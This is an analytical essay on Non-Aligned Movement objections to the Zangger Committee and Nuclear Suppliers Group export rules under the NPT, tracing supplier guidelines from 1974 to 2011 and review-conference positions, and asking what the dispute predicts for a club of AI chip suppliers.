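# Non-Aligned Movement objections to nuclear supplier groups, and what they predict for an AI supplier club

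## The treaty's exchange of promises, the supplier groups and the states that object

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Five of its parties had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all the others have promised never to acquire one. In exchange, they received promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament.

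The governments that export nuclear equipment have also agreed on common conditions of sale outside the treaty, through informal groups known as supplier clubs. Since the 1970s developing states have objected, mostly through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), that these rules infringe their treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. NAM members form the largest caucus in the NPT. The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a few states now control exports of the most advanced AI chips, and many others want to share in the technology's benefits.

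### Why a fuel plant can also serve a weapons programme

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5 per cent. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas through a series of centrifuges. If the operator keeps passing the product through the centrifuges, the share rises to about 90 per cent, which is weapons-grade. The operator can use the same machines to make reactor fuel or weapons material, but must run them for longer and connect them differently to make weapons material.

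A second route to a bomb uses plutonium. Some of the uranium in a reactor's fuel turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates out by dissolving the spent fuel. The operator can then use the plutonium in new fuel or in a weapon. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) treats enrichment and reprocessing as the centre of the legal dispute. Suppliers call them sensitive technology and restrict them more tightly than anything else they sell. According to Goodman, developing states reply that the NPT does not distinguish sensitive technology from other nuclear technology.

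Much of the nuclear field is far removed from either process. By Goodman's count, thirty-one countries generate nuclear power. Radiation therapy for cancer, food preservation and similar applications are used nearly everywhere. A weapons programme also needs non-nuclear goods, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and high-strength steel. These goods are called dual-use because they have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, so an exporter who refuses to sell them may be denying them to a car factory.

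### What the parties promised one another

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides its parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and no later test can change its class. Under Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the others promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them.

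Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under the article's second paragraph, usually cited as III.2, no party may export "source or special fissionable material", or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make, process or use special fissionable material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless Article III safeguards will cover the material. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

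The non-aligned states accept that the treaty has its own export control, but Article III.2 leaves much unsettled. It has no list of equipment, and the treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". It also does not cover dual-use items or know-how, such as the design of a reactor. Argentina made this last point on behalf of the exporters at the 2022 review conference, in a statement collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Someone had to fill these gaps, and the treaty did not appoint anyone to do it. Article III.3 also limits the inspections themselves, which must comply with Article IV and "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties".

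The developing states cite Article IV. Under its first paragraph, no one may read the treaty as taking away or limiting a right that it calls "inalienable". The right belongs to "all the Parties" and covers research into nuclear energy, its production and its use, as long as the purposes are peaceful. Parties hold this right "without discrimination" and must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Goodman reads the paragraph as recognising a right that states already had as sovereigns, without granting or enlarging it. Goodman also holds that the right is conditional on the inspections in Article III, although the paragraph names only Articles I and II.

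The second paragraph of Article IV sets out what states owe each other. Every party has a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and all parties "undertake to facilitate" that exchange. Those "in a position to do so" shall also cooperate in developing peaceful applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The paragraph sets no price, quantity or date and names no particular technology. The main legal question in the dispute is whether it obliges suppliers to supply.

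In Article VI, the last of these promises, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, again with no deadline.

The promises are not equally enforceable, which explains much of the later bitterness. A non-nuclear-weapon state has a defined legal duty not to divert nuclear material to weapons, and inspectors check its compliance, but there is no measurable standard for how much a rich state must do to facilitate exchange or how quickly a nuclear-weapon state must negotiate disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), on peaceful uses, told that year's review conference that Article IV is an integral part of the treaty's "grand bargain". These states therefore see access to technology as part of what the other side promised in return for their own commitments.

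### Two levels of inspection

Before the NPT, IAEA inspectors checked only the plants or materials named in an agreement. Since 1971 the standard form has been the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which older texts call "full-scope safeguards". The state accepts inspection of all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control, and the IAEA has the right and the duty to carry it out. In practice, the state declares what it has and inspectors check the declaration against the material. A state that hides a plant is harder to catch this way, as became clear in the early 1990s from the secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea.

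The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. A state that concludes one gives the agency more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can look for undeclared activity. Without one, the agency cannot confirm that a state has no nuclear material beyond what it has declared. The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 182 states had a comprehensive agreement, according to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Of these, 142 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and a further 13 states had signed one without ratifying it.

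A minority of states have comprehensive safeguards but not the Additional Protocol. Several supplier states want to make the protocol a condition of new nuclear supply, while the non-aligned states answer that the NPT requires only comprehensive safeguards. Maletta and colleagues report that Brazil regards the protocol as an unnecessary burden when the nuclear-weapon states do so little about disarmament. A state can therefore be a party in good standing, having accepted the required inspections and not been found in breach, and still fall short of what some exporters want.

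### The two supplier clubs

The older club is the Zangger Committee. Fifteen exporting or potentially exporting states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what Article III.2 covered and to keep any of them from winning orders by asking for weaker safeguards. They wrote a "trigger list" of nuclear items whose export requires safeguards in the receiving state. According to the committee's March 2026 working paper, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, it now has 39 members. All are NPT parties that can supply items on the list, and they decide by consensus, including on whom to admit. The members agreed at the outset that their decisions would not be legally binding. Each declares that it will apply the common understandings through its own export legislation and licenses its own exports.

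The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the larger and more controversial club. Seven governments started it in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device: the United States and the Soviet Union, together with Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Its *Participants* page now lists 48 governments. They are called "participating governments" rather than members because, as the *NSG FAQ* explains, no treaty underlies the group. They meet once a year in plenary, decide by consensus and have no permanent secretariat; Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork. One set of guidelines covers specifically nuclear items and related technology, and another covers dual-use items. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, notes that the group has no formal mechanism to enforce them. Each government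 decides on licence applications under its own national law.

The NSG is more than a discussion forum. When a participant refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, which have agreed not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused. One refusal can therefore affect a buyer's chances with the other 47 governments. Governments may also declare that they follow the guidelines without joining the group. India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have done so, and all except Israel belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The NSG says the declaration gives them no rights or privileges.

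The Zangger Committee's conditions of supply cover exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The buyer must not divert the goods to weapons, must accept IAEA safeguards on them, and must not pass them on to another such state that refuses safeguards. Treaty parties have already accepted more than that under Article III, so the committee asks almost nothing new of them. The NSG guidelines, by contrast, apply to sales to all non-nuclear-weapon states, including treaty parties, and go beyond the treaty's text. This is why most of the non-aligned anger is directed at the NSG. The NSG replies that most of its participants are themselves large importers of nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as any other buyer.

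### The states that object, and where they do it

Leaders who wanted to join neither the American nor the Soviet camp founded the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* lists 121 member states, from Singapore and Saudi Arabia to Chad and Haiti. The movement has no constitution or permanent secretariat. It decides by consensus, which in practice means substantial agreement rather than unanimity. A joint text is therefore good evidence of what the movement as a whole will endorse, but weaker evidence of how strongly any one member feels about a given sentence.

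Non-Aligned Movement members that are parties to the NPT act within it as the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties. The group excludes India and Pakistan, which belong to the movement but never joined the treaty. It speaks through one delegation, in recent years usually Indonesia's, and submits joint working papers, which state its positions and often include wording for the conference to adopt. It submitted ten to the 2019 preparatory meeting. For the 2025 meeting, *Working papers*, an archive kept by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, lists joint papers on subjects including disarmament, nuclear testing, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

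The main audience for these papers is the review conference. The treaty provided for one after five years, and the parties have normally held another every five years since, with preparatory meetings in between. Three Main Committees divide the treaty's articles among themselves. The first covers disarmament and the ban on spreading weapons, the second covers safeguards, and the third covers peaceful uses. The supplier clubs report to the second committee because they regard export controls as a way of carrying out Article III. The non-aligned states also raise export controls in the third, because they see them as bearing on Article IV, which deals with peaceful uses.

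Each party has one vote, but the conference votes only as a last resort. Under the draft rules for 2026, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, delegates must first exhaust all efforts at consensus on matters of substance. The president then defers any vote for 48 hours to try again, and only after that can a two-thirds majority decide. In practice, a single state can block a final document. Goodman recalls that Russia did so in 2022 over wording about its invasion of Ukraine. Chairs have found ways around such obstacles. In 1985, the conference president secured a declaration with devices such as "agreeing to disagree", according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

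Of the ten conferences between 1975 and 2022, only those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final document. The 1995 conference, which extended the treaty indefinitely, adopted separate decisions instead. Both suppliers and objectors like to cite language that a committee accepted in a year when the conference as a whole agreed on nothing. Such language shows what delegates were willing to accept at the time, but it does not record a decision by the parties.

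Suppliers and objectors partly overlap. Belarus and South Africa are full members of the movement and belong to both supplier clubs. The movement's technical cooperation centre, the NAM CSSTC, lists 18 observer states, nine of which take part in the NSG.

| State | Place in the movement | In the NSG since | In the Zangger Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Member | 2000 | Yes |
| South Africa | Member | 1995 | Yes |
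| Argentina | Observer | 1994 | Yes |
| Brazil | Observer | 1996 | No |
| China | Observer | 2004 | Yes |
| Croatia | Observer | 2005 | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Observer | 2002 | Yes |
| Mexico | Observer | 2012 | No |
| Russia | Observer | 1974 | Yes |
| Serbia | Observer | 2013 | No |
| Ukraine | Observer | 1996 | Yes |

Some of these states raise the complaint inside the NSG. Between 2023 and 2026 the chair passed from Brazil to South Africa to Argentina. Maletta and colleagues note that Brazil and Argentina, while chairing the group, both spoke of balancing security against the effect of controls on technological development. China went further and sponsored General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which gave critics of export controls a new forum. Still, only two of the movement's 121 full members belong to the NSG, and nearly all the states it speaks for had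 no part in writing the rules.

### Four charges

The Indonesian statement of May 2026 contains, in diplomatic language, all the main complaints of the past fifty years. The first is breach, the claim that suppliers violate Article IV by restricting peaceful nuclear exports to other treaty parties. The second is a double standard, meaning that suppliers treat like cases differently on a ground the rule does not recognise, as when states that never joined the treaty obtain nuclear technology that its parties struggle to get. The third is exclusion, the charge that "non inclusive" clubs write the rules and recipients have no say in them. The last is deprivation, the claim that developing states lose access to technology they need for peaceful purposes.

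These charges need separate tests, because a control could be lawful but still unfair, or made unfairly but still do the recipients little harm. They would also carry over easily to another technology. States that control advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or models might form an AI supplier club with common export rules. Suppose they did so alongside a treaty with an access promise, a clause promising to share AI or its benefits with all the parties. Which of the four charges would the states outside the club bring, and which would be true?

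## How export rules grew beyond what the treaty requires

All four charges concern rules that suppliers wrote in steps between 1974 and 2011, usually after a state had used civilian purchases for military purposes. The first step did little more than define words in the treaty. By 2011, suppliers were asking some treaty parties for an inspection agreement that the treaty does not require.

### The trigger list of 1974

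The treaty does not define equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so a firm that made pumps could not tell whether its pumps counted. The Zangger Committee worked on this question in confidential meetings between March 1971 and August 1974, though no crisis had prompted it to.

The committee answered in two memoranda, which the UN Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995) describes. The first adopted the definition of nuclear material in the IAEA's statute. The second listed reactors and their parts, non-nuclear reactor materials such as heavy water, and plants for making fuel, reprocessing it and enriching uranium. The IAEA published both in September 1974. Members agreed that every item must meet the "especially designed or prepared" test.

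The committee's three conditions of supply for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty also stay close to its text. Article III.2 requires safeguards, and the condition on re-export stops a buyer from evading them through a third country. The remaining condition, a pledge not to divert the goods to weapons, is not in Article III.2, but preventing such diversion is the purpose of safeguards under Article III.1.

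Members have since lengthened the list as technology changed. They added detail on centrifuges in 1984, on reprocessing in 1985 and on gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, in 1990. The UN Secretariat noted that in 1995 they were still considering whether Article III.2 covered uranium conversion plants, which change uranium from one chemical form to another. Members added these plants in March 2000, according to the Zangger Committee (2026). They evidently treated the clause as a limit on what they could list.

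### The London guidelines

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, explains that the reactor had no safeguards partly because the two governments had agreed on the transfer before the IAEA existed. A party to the NPT could not lawfully have made the same sale in 1974. But American officials were worried about France, a major exporter that had not signed the NPT and would not work through the Zangger Committee because of its link to the treaty.

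Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, therefore approved separate talks. He chose a small "low visibility" meeting over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France joined only after he promised that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November.

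The participants knew how this would look to outsiders. French officials told the Americans that they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Stewart found that in November 1975 the group discussed admitting developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. It also did not invite Australia, a uranium producer, because it would then have felt obliged to invite others, such as South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

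After leaks to the press, the members decided in September 1977 to publish their rules. American officials gave their reasons in a confidential State Department telegram to embassies, *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977). They would have preferred to wait for stricter rules, but they saw merit in "defusing the criticism of the suppliers' efforts as a secret cartel". They also suspected that outsiders thought the rules were harsher than they were. The IAEA released the text in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments.

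The London guidelines took over the Zangger list and added conditions. The buyer's government had to give a formal assurance that it would not use the goods for any nuclear explosion, and it had to protect nuclear material against theft. Under the "know-how clause", it also had to accept safeguards on plants it later built with the supplied technology. This clause goes beyond Article III.2 of the treaty. Without it, a buyer could have copied an inspected plant and run the copy without inspectors. The 1992 text, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, applies the clause to any plant "of the same type" that the buyer builds within an agreed period.

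The guidelines treated enrichment and reprocessing separately from other nuclear exports. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling either, and to encourage buyers to accept a multinational plant, or one with supplier involvement, instead of a purely national one. The buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. American negotiators had wanted to make supplier involvement compulsory, but settled for encouragement after strong opposition.

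The group could not agree on whether to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to, although the United States did not press the point while Kissinger needed French cooperation. France refused, calling the idea "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". A state outside the treaty could therefore still buy a reactor and show inspectors only that reactor and the material that passed through it.

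France also thought it discriminatory to tie export policy to NPT membership. Stewart reports that in November 1975 it sought confirmation that the guidelines would cover sales to treaty parties as well as to other states. This helps to explain why guidelines prompted by a state outside the treaty placed new conditions on states that had already renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection. Some of these conditions changed little for such states. The know-how clause, for instance, had almost no effect on a government whose plants were all open to inspectors anyway. But physical protection, the 20 per cent limit and the policy of restraint were real additions.

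The conditions did not apply when the buyer was a nuclear-weapon state. At the September 1977 meeting, West Germany, with some support from Japan and Canada, tried and failed to remove this exemption. According to the State Department, the Germans worried about publishing rules that seemed to extend the distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states "even beyond that in the NPT".

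### Interpreting a clause and adding to it

The trigger list interprets a treaty clause, while the London guidelines add conditions that the clause does not contain. A club that interprets a clause is deciding what it already covers. Every party to the treaty owes the underlying duty whether or not it belongs to the club, and a party that disagrees can argue from the text that the club has misread it. The authority for added conditions comes from the members' freedom to choose their customers, so an objector has to show that something else in the treaty limits that freedom. In the nuclear case, objectors to the added conditions therefore have to rely on Article IV rather than Article III.2.

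The UN Secretariat reported in 1995 that developing countries largely accepted the Zangger list as a clarification of the treaty, but objected to the London guidelines because these went beyond it. British officials made a similar distinction in 1981, when they wanted common controls on centrifuge components. They took their proposal to the Zangger Committee partly because its authority came from NPT commitments, which made it "less open to criticism by the G77", the bloc of developing states at the United Nations.

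The British choice made it hard to control goods that also had non-nuclear uses. As early as 1976, Britain had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that control the speed of motors, for a centrifuge plant. Lifts and many other machines also use inverters, although centrifuges need ones that run at unusually high frequencies. A committee confined to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use could do little about them. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own inverter exports and asked other governments, one at a time, to do the same. Stewart judges the resulting controls slow and patchy.

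The London group might have coordinated export rules, but it held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. France would not accept comprehensive safeguards and feared that another meeting would anger developing countries. The Carter administration had moved its campaign against reprocessing to a separate international study.

The line between interpreting the treaty and adding to it can also shift. The London group was the first to put heavy water production plants on its list. The Zangger Committee did the same in December 1978, reasoning that since it already controlled heavy water, it should also control the plants that make it. The Committee thus presented the London group's addition as part of Article III.2.

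### Two new rules after Iraq

Iraq ran its secret weapons programme while it was an NPT party under comprehensive safeguards. It bought dual-use items that no guideline covered and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later said that the suppliers already knew about the problem before Iraq, but that the war gave them the support they needed to reach early agreement. British files on Pakistan support his account.

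At a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, the group adopted a second set of guidelines, for dual-use items that could contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive or to fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. An exporter of machine tools now had to consider what the buyer would do with them, even if the buyer's government had signed the NPT. The group also set up a system for notifying refusals at the meeting. As Pretorius explains in *Nuclear Politics of Denial* (2013), a government that refuses a sale reviews the decision after three years, and the system also protects that country's firms from losing the order to a competitor.

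The dual-use guidelines plainly go beyond what the treaty requires. In its own history, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group accepts that dual-use items cannot count as especially designed or prepared and so "fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate". It bases the guidelines on the treaty's purpose and on a recommendation from a committee of the 1990 review conference. The guidelines also have a strong practical justification, since a rule limited to the trigger list had failed against Iraq, a treaty party.

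The Warsaw meeting also settled the 1970s dispute over whether to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. France had removed the main obstacle by announcing that it would join the NPT, which it did in August 1992. The members declared the policy in Warsaw and wrote it into the guidelines at Lucerne in 1993. They allowed exceptions on safety grounds and let existing contracts continue.

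This condition less clearly goes beyond Article III.2. The clause calls for "the safeguards required by this Article", and the article's first paragraph requires safeguards on all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Together, the two paragraphs could mean that the treaty had always forbidden sales to states without comprehensive safeguards. The Zangger Committee had chosen the narrower reading, under which inspectors need to cover only the exported goods and the material connected with them. The 1993 condition is therefore either an addition to the treaty or a stricter interpretation of it. Either way, it placed no new burden on treaty parties, because they had already accepted such inspection. It also gave them an advantage over states outside the treaty, until the group exempted India in 2008.

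### The supplier's judgement

Until 1994, a treaty party in good standing could meet the conditions for buying ordinary nuclear goods by giving the required assurances and showing its safeguards agreement. At its Madrid meeting that year, the group added the non-proliferation principle. Regardless of the other provisions, suppliers should authorise a trigger-list sale "only when they are satisfied" that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The history that the IAEA circulated says the principle is for "rare but important cases" in which membership of the treaty does not guarantee that a state will keep to it. It does not name the states, but Iraq and North Korea both fit the description.

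This changed the test a buyer faces. A government that can prove it has a safeguards agreement still has no way to prove that a supplier ought to be satisfied. The principle sets no standard of evidence and gives the buyer no appeal. Article III.2 contains nothing similar. Article I offers some support by forbidding the nuclear-weapon states to assist anyone else's weapons programme "in any way", but it does not place that duty on the other suppliers.

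The next changes followed the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had supplied sensitive equipment to Libya. In 2004 the group adopted a "catch-all" rule that governments should be able to control goods on neither list if the buyer may intend them for a weapons programme. In 2005 it agreed on a procedure for suspending supply to states that break their safeguards agreements. It also made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for nuclear supply and a factor to consider for dual-use goods. These measures, too, go beyond what Article III.2 requires.

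### The bargain of 2011

The Khan affair also set off a seven-year argument about enrichment and reprocessing. In a 2004 speech, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse this technology to every state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. He also wanted to let only states that had signed an Additional Protocol import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. Most members of the group rejected the first proposal, but the United States insisted on it until 2008, when, according to Pretorius, it accepted that buyers could qualify by meeting criteria.

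The members then argued over the criteria. Some were factual, such as NPT membership, full compliance with the treaty and adequate physical protection. Others required judgement, such as whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent" reason for wanting the technology. Among developed states, Canada, Spain and Switzerland also objected to a proposal to supply enrichment equipment as a "black box" that the buyer could operate but not copy, because their own industries might want to improve the machines.

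Brazil, Argentina and South Africa opposed one of the proposed criteria, which required an Additional Protocol in force. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had a protocol. Brazilian officials argued that their constitution and treaties already ruled out nuclear weapons, and some called the protocol a form of industrial espionage. Pretorius suggests that both governments may also have worried that the required declarations could expose undeclared nuclear work from before the 1990s, though neither has said so openly. This is an inference by outside analysts and should carry less weight than the reasons officials gave.

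Brazil and Argentina had a joint inspection body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991. A November 2008 draft accepted an IAEA-approved regional arrangement in place of the Additional Protocol if it worked "to achieve the same objective". Only ABACC and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency, qualified. Euratom already had an Additional Protocol, so in practice the exception served only Brazil and Argentina, both members of the group writing the rule. Critics pointed out that ABACC does not give the IAEA access as wide as the protocol does.

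The compromise isolated South Africa. It had concluded an Additional Protocol in 2002 and would have met the condition itself, so some Western commentators found its resistance baffling. Abdul Minty, its chief representative in the group, told Pretorius in May 2011 that South Africa objected to the exception, not the protocol. South African officials thought it hypocritical to demand the protocol of everyone else while excusing two of the group's own members. That objection cannot be the whole explanation, because South Africa had opposed the condition before the exception existed, and Pretorius describes the new argument as a change of strategy.

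Pretorius traces South Africa's position to its membership of the Non-Aligned Movement. Egypt, a fellow member, was in good standing but had no protocol, and had refused further commitments until Israel's nuclear programme received international attention. South Africa also wanted to keep enrichment open for commercial reasons, so that it could process its own uranium before exporting it.

The group adopted the final text at Noordwijk on 24 June 2011. It moved the Additional Protocol from the list of criteria for buyers to a separate paragraph, under which suppliers should authorise a sale only when the recipient has comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". Such agreements may include a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. A draft had recognised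 only regional arrangements made before a certain year, but the final text dropped that limit, so in theory South Africa and Egypt could set up their own arrangement and qualify.

The members interpreted "pending this" differently. Brazil does not think the words oblige it ever to conclude a protocol. The United States holds that the group will keep the matter under review. Mark Hibbs, an analyst whom Pretorius cites, doubts that any supplier would keep selling sensitive technology to Brazil or Argentina without a protocol. The wording ended the negotiation without fully resolving the disagreement. The new rule was also the group's clearest addition to the treaty's requirements because, unlike the 1993 condition, it could exclude a party in good standing.

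The group's history to May 2026 lists no comparable change since then, and the latest revisions are technical. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported in slides for the 2026 review conference that its 2025 plenary had lowered the temperature range in the dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand, and had added helium to the entry. The IAEA published the consolidated guidelines on 21 April 2026. The Zangger Committee clarified in November 2025 that its list covers heavy water and deuterium, the form of hydrogen in heavy water, only when the buyer wants them for a nuclear reactor.

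### One buyer, three requests

The table shows which common rules would have applied, at different dates, to a treaty party in good standing with comprehensive safeguards but no Additional Protocol, roughly Egypt's position in 2011. It covers requests to foreign suppliers for reactor fuel, a machine tool on the dual-use list and an enrichment plant. The 1975 column omits the London guidelines, which the group agreed on only in November of that year and kept secret. Individual governments could set stricter rules at any date.

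| Request | 1975 | 1978 | 1993 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Article III.2 and the trigger list: safeguards, which the buyer already has | London guidelines: also a peaceful-use assurance, physical protection and limits on retransfer | Also comprehensive safeguards, which the buyer already has | Also the 1994 principle: the supplier must be satisfied about the buyer |
| Dual-use machine tool | No common rule | No common rule | Dual-use guidelines: the supplier weighs the risk, and notifies the others if it refuses | The same, with the buyer's own export controls as a further factor |
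| Enrichment plant | Article III.2 and the trigger list: safeguards, which the buyer already has | London guidelines: restraint, a 20 per cent limit and the know-how clause, besides the conditions for fuel | Also comprehensive safeguards, which the buyer already has | Also the 1994 principle and the 2011 criteria: the buyer fails for lack of a protocol or an approved regional arrangement |

The buyer's conduct is the same in every column. Buying fuel becomes only a little harder, since most governments can give the assurances that suppliers added in 1978, although after 1994 a sale also depends on the supplier's opinion of the buyer. The machine tool, at first under no common rule, comes to require a case-by-case decision. The rules change most for the enrichment plant. In 1975 they allowed a willing supplier to sell one under safeguards, but in 2011 they advised every supplier in the group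 to refuse. The buyer could remove that obstacle by concluding an Additional Protocol, but it would still have to meet the other criteria and satisfy the supplier that the plant would not contribute to a weapons programme.

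## What non-aligned states have said at review conferences since 1975

While suppliers were adding these conditions, the parties to the NPT held eleven review conferences, where developing states complained about export controls. These complaints rarely decided whether a conference succeeded, but the long record of joint papers and negotiated language shows fairly precisely what these states objected to and what they were willing to accept.

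### 1975: support for controls on outsiders

Fifty-eight parties attended the review conference in Geneva in May 1975. The Zangger Committee's trigger list had been public for less than a year, and the London group had first met only the month before. The *PPNN Briefing Book*, a handbook for conference delegates, notes that delegates knew about the London group (Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues, 2000). But the group had not yet agreed on any guidelines that they could criticize.

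In the final declaration of the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (1975), the parties favored export controls. They noted that suppliers had adopted minimum safeguards requirements for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. They urged both suppliers and recipients to accept stronger requirements, in particular inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities in those states. Under Article IV, they noted "with satisfaction" that nobody had identified anything in the treaty as affecting the inalienable right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

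Developing states could support this because the controls applied to other states. The parties also recommended that governments "give weight to adherence to the Treaty by recipient States" when deciding on nuclear exports and aid. A state that had renounced nuclear weapons should therefore have found it easier to buy than one that had not, and many later complaints are based on that expectation.

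The main argument over exports in 1975 was among Western suppliers, who disagreed on whether Article III.2 required comprehensive safeguards in the buying state. The conference only took note of the "considered view of many Parties" that it did. The parties also expressed "serious concern" that the arms race was "continuing unabated", but neither exports nor disarmament prevented agreement. On the last day, they adopted a text that the president, Inga Thorsson of Sweden, had submitted the day before.

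### 1980: the complaint in full

In 1977, at nuclear energy conferences in Persepolis and Salzburg, many developing states complained of unfair restrictions. The suppliers published the London guidelines in February 1978, before the next review conference. In March, the United States passed its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of all American nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states.

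In 1980 the Group of 77 (G77) argued that suppliers were not honouring NPT parties' right to nuclear technology under Article IV. According to Bailey and colleagues, it wanted suppliers to keep to existing contracts with treaty parties and not to force renegotiation by threatening to cut off supplies. It also wanted an end to unilateral supply conditions and more help for developing states. Ethiopia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sri Lanka were among those that criticised the suppliers' export policies in the general debate. In a rare agreement, the Western and Soviet blocs both replied that they were honouring Article IV and that technical assistance had increased considerably since 1975.

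The UN Secretariat wrote in its 1995 paper that developing states objected because they thought the London group had exaggerated the risk of misuse and made it harder for them to get technology they needed for economic development. They wanted to take part in writing the suppliers' rules and did not think publishing them was enough. They accepted the Zangger list as workable, but "not necessarily as a preferable option".

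The 1980 conference did not agree on a final declaration, but its committees left drafts. Negotiators at such meetings put square brackets around disputed words, so text without brackets is generally acceptable to all the delegations. *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000* (Stoiber 2003) compares the agreed and unbracketed texts. One unbracketed sentence from 1980 states that unilateral supply conditions introduced "without consultation among the Parties" had been "a cause of concern". Stoiber, a former American official, reads this as a coded reference to the London guidelines. It fits the American act at least as well, since one government had passed that alone. In either case, the suppliers present accepted the sentence, perhaps because it did not name anyone or include a demand.

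Delegates that year also agreed that others should respect "each country's choices and decisions" in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and later conferences have consistently reaffirmed the phrase. According to Stoiber, importing states wanted this wording because they feared that suppliers would limit access to certain technologies for political reasons.

Accounts differ on why the conference failed. The UN Secretariat attributes the failure to two issues, disarmament under Article VI and whether comprehensive safeguards should be a condition of supply. Bailey and colleagues call the differences over export controls a "contributory factor". The conference president, Ismet Kittani of Iraq, reported "almost complete unanimity" on the language for Articles III and IV and "disappointing" progress on disarmament. MP-IDSA also blames outside events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

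These accounts are compatible if the supply dispute was real but narrow. The condition would have burdened only states outside the treaty, so the dispute was not quite the developing states' own. Suppliers had also split over the condition in 1975, and Western suppliers again failed to agree on it in Luxembourg in 1984. Supply rules therefore deserve some of the blame for the failure in 1980, though probably less than disarmament, and disagreement among suppliers accounts for part of the supply rules' share.

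### 1985 and 1990: equality and the Zangger Committee

By 1985, the UN Secretariat found, the remaining misgivings about export controls "increasingly related to political principles, such as the equality of all States parties" and less to economic harm. Nuclear power was losing its appeal worldwide, so a lost sale probably mattered less, though this does not fully explain the change. At the same time, more governments feared that other states would acquire nuclear weapons.

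The shift from an economic complaint to one about equality made the objection harder for suppliers to answer with aid or sales figures. A state that can buy everything it wants has no economic complaint, but it may still resent conditions that a few other governments wrote.

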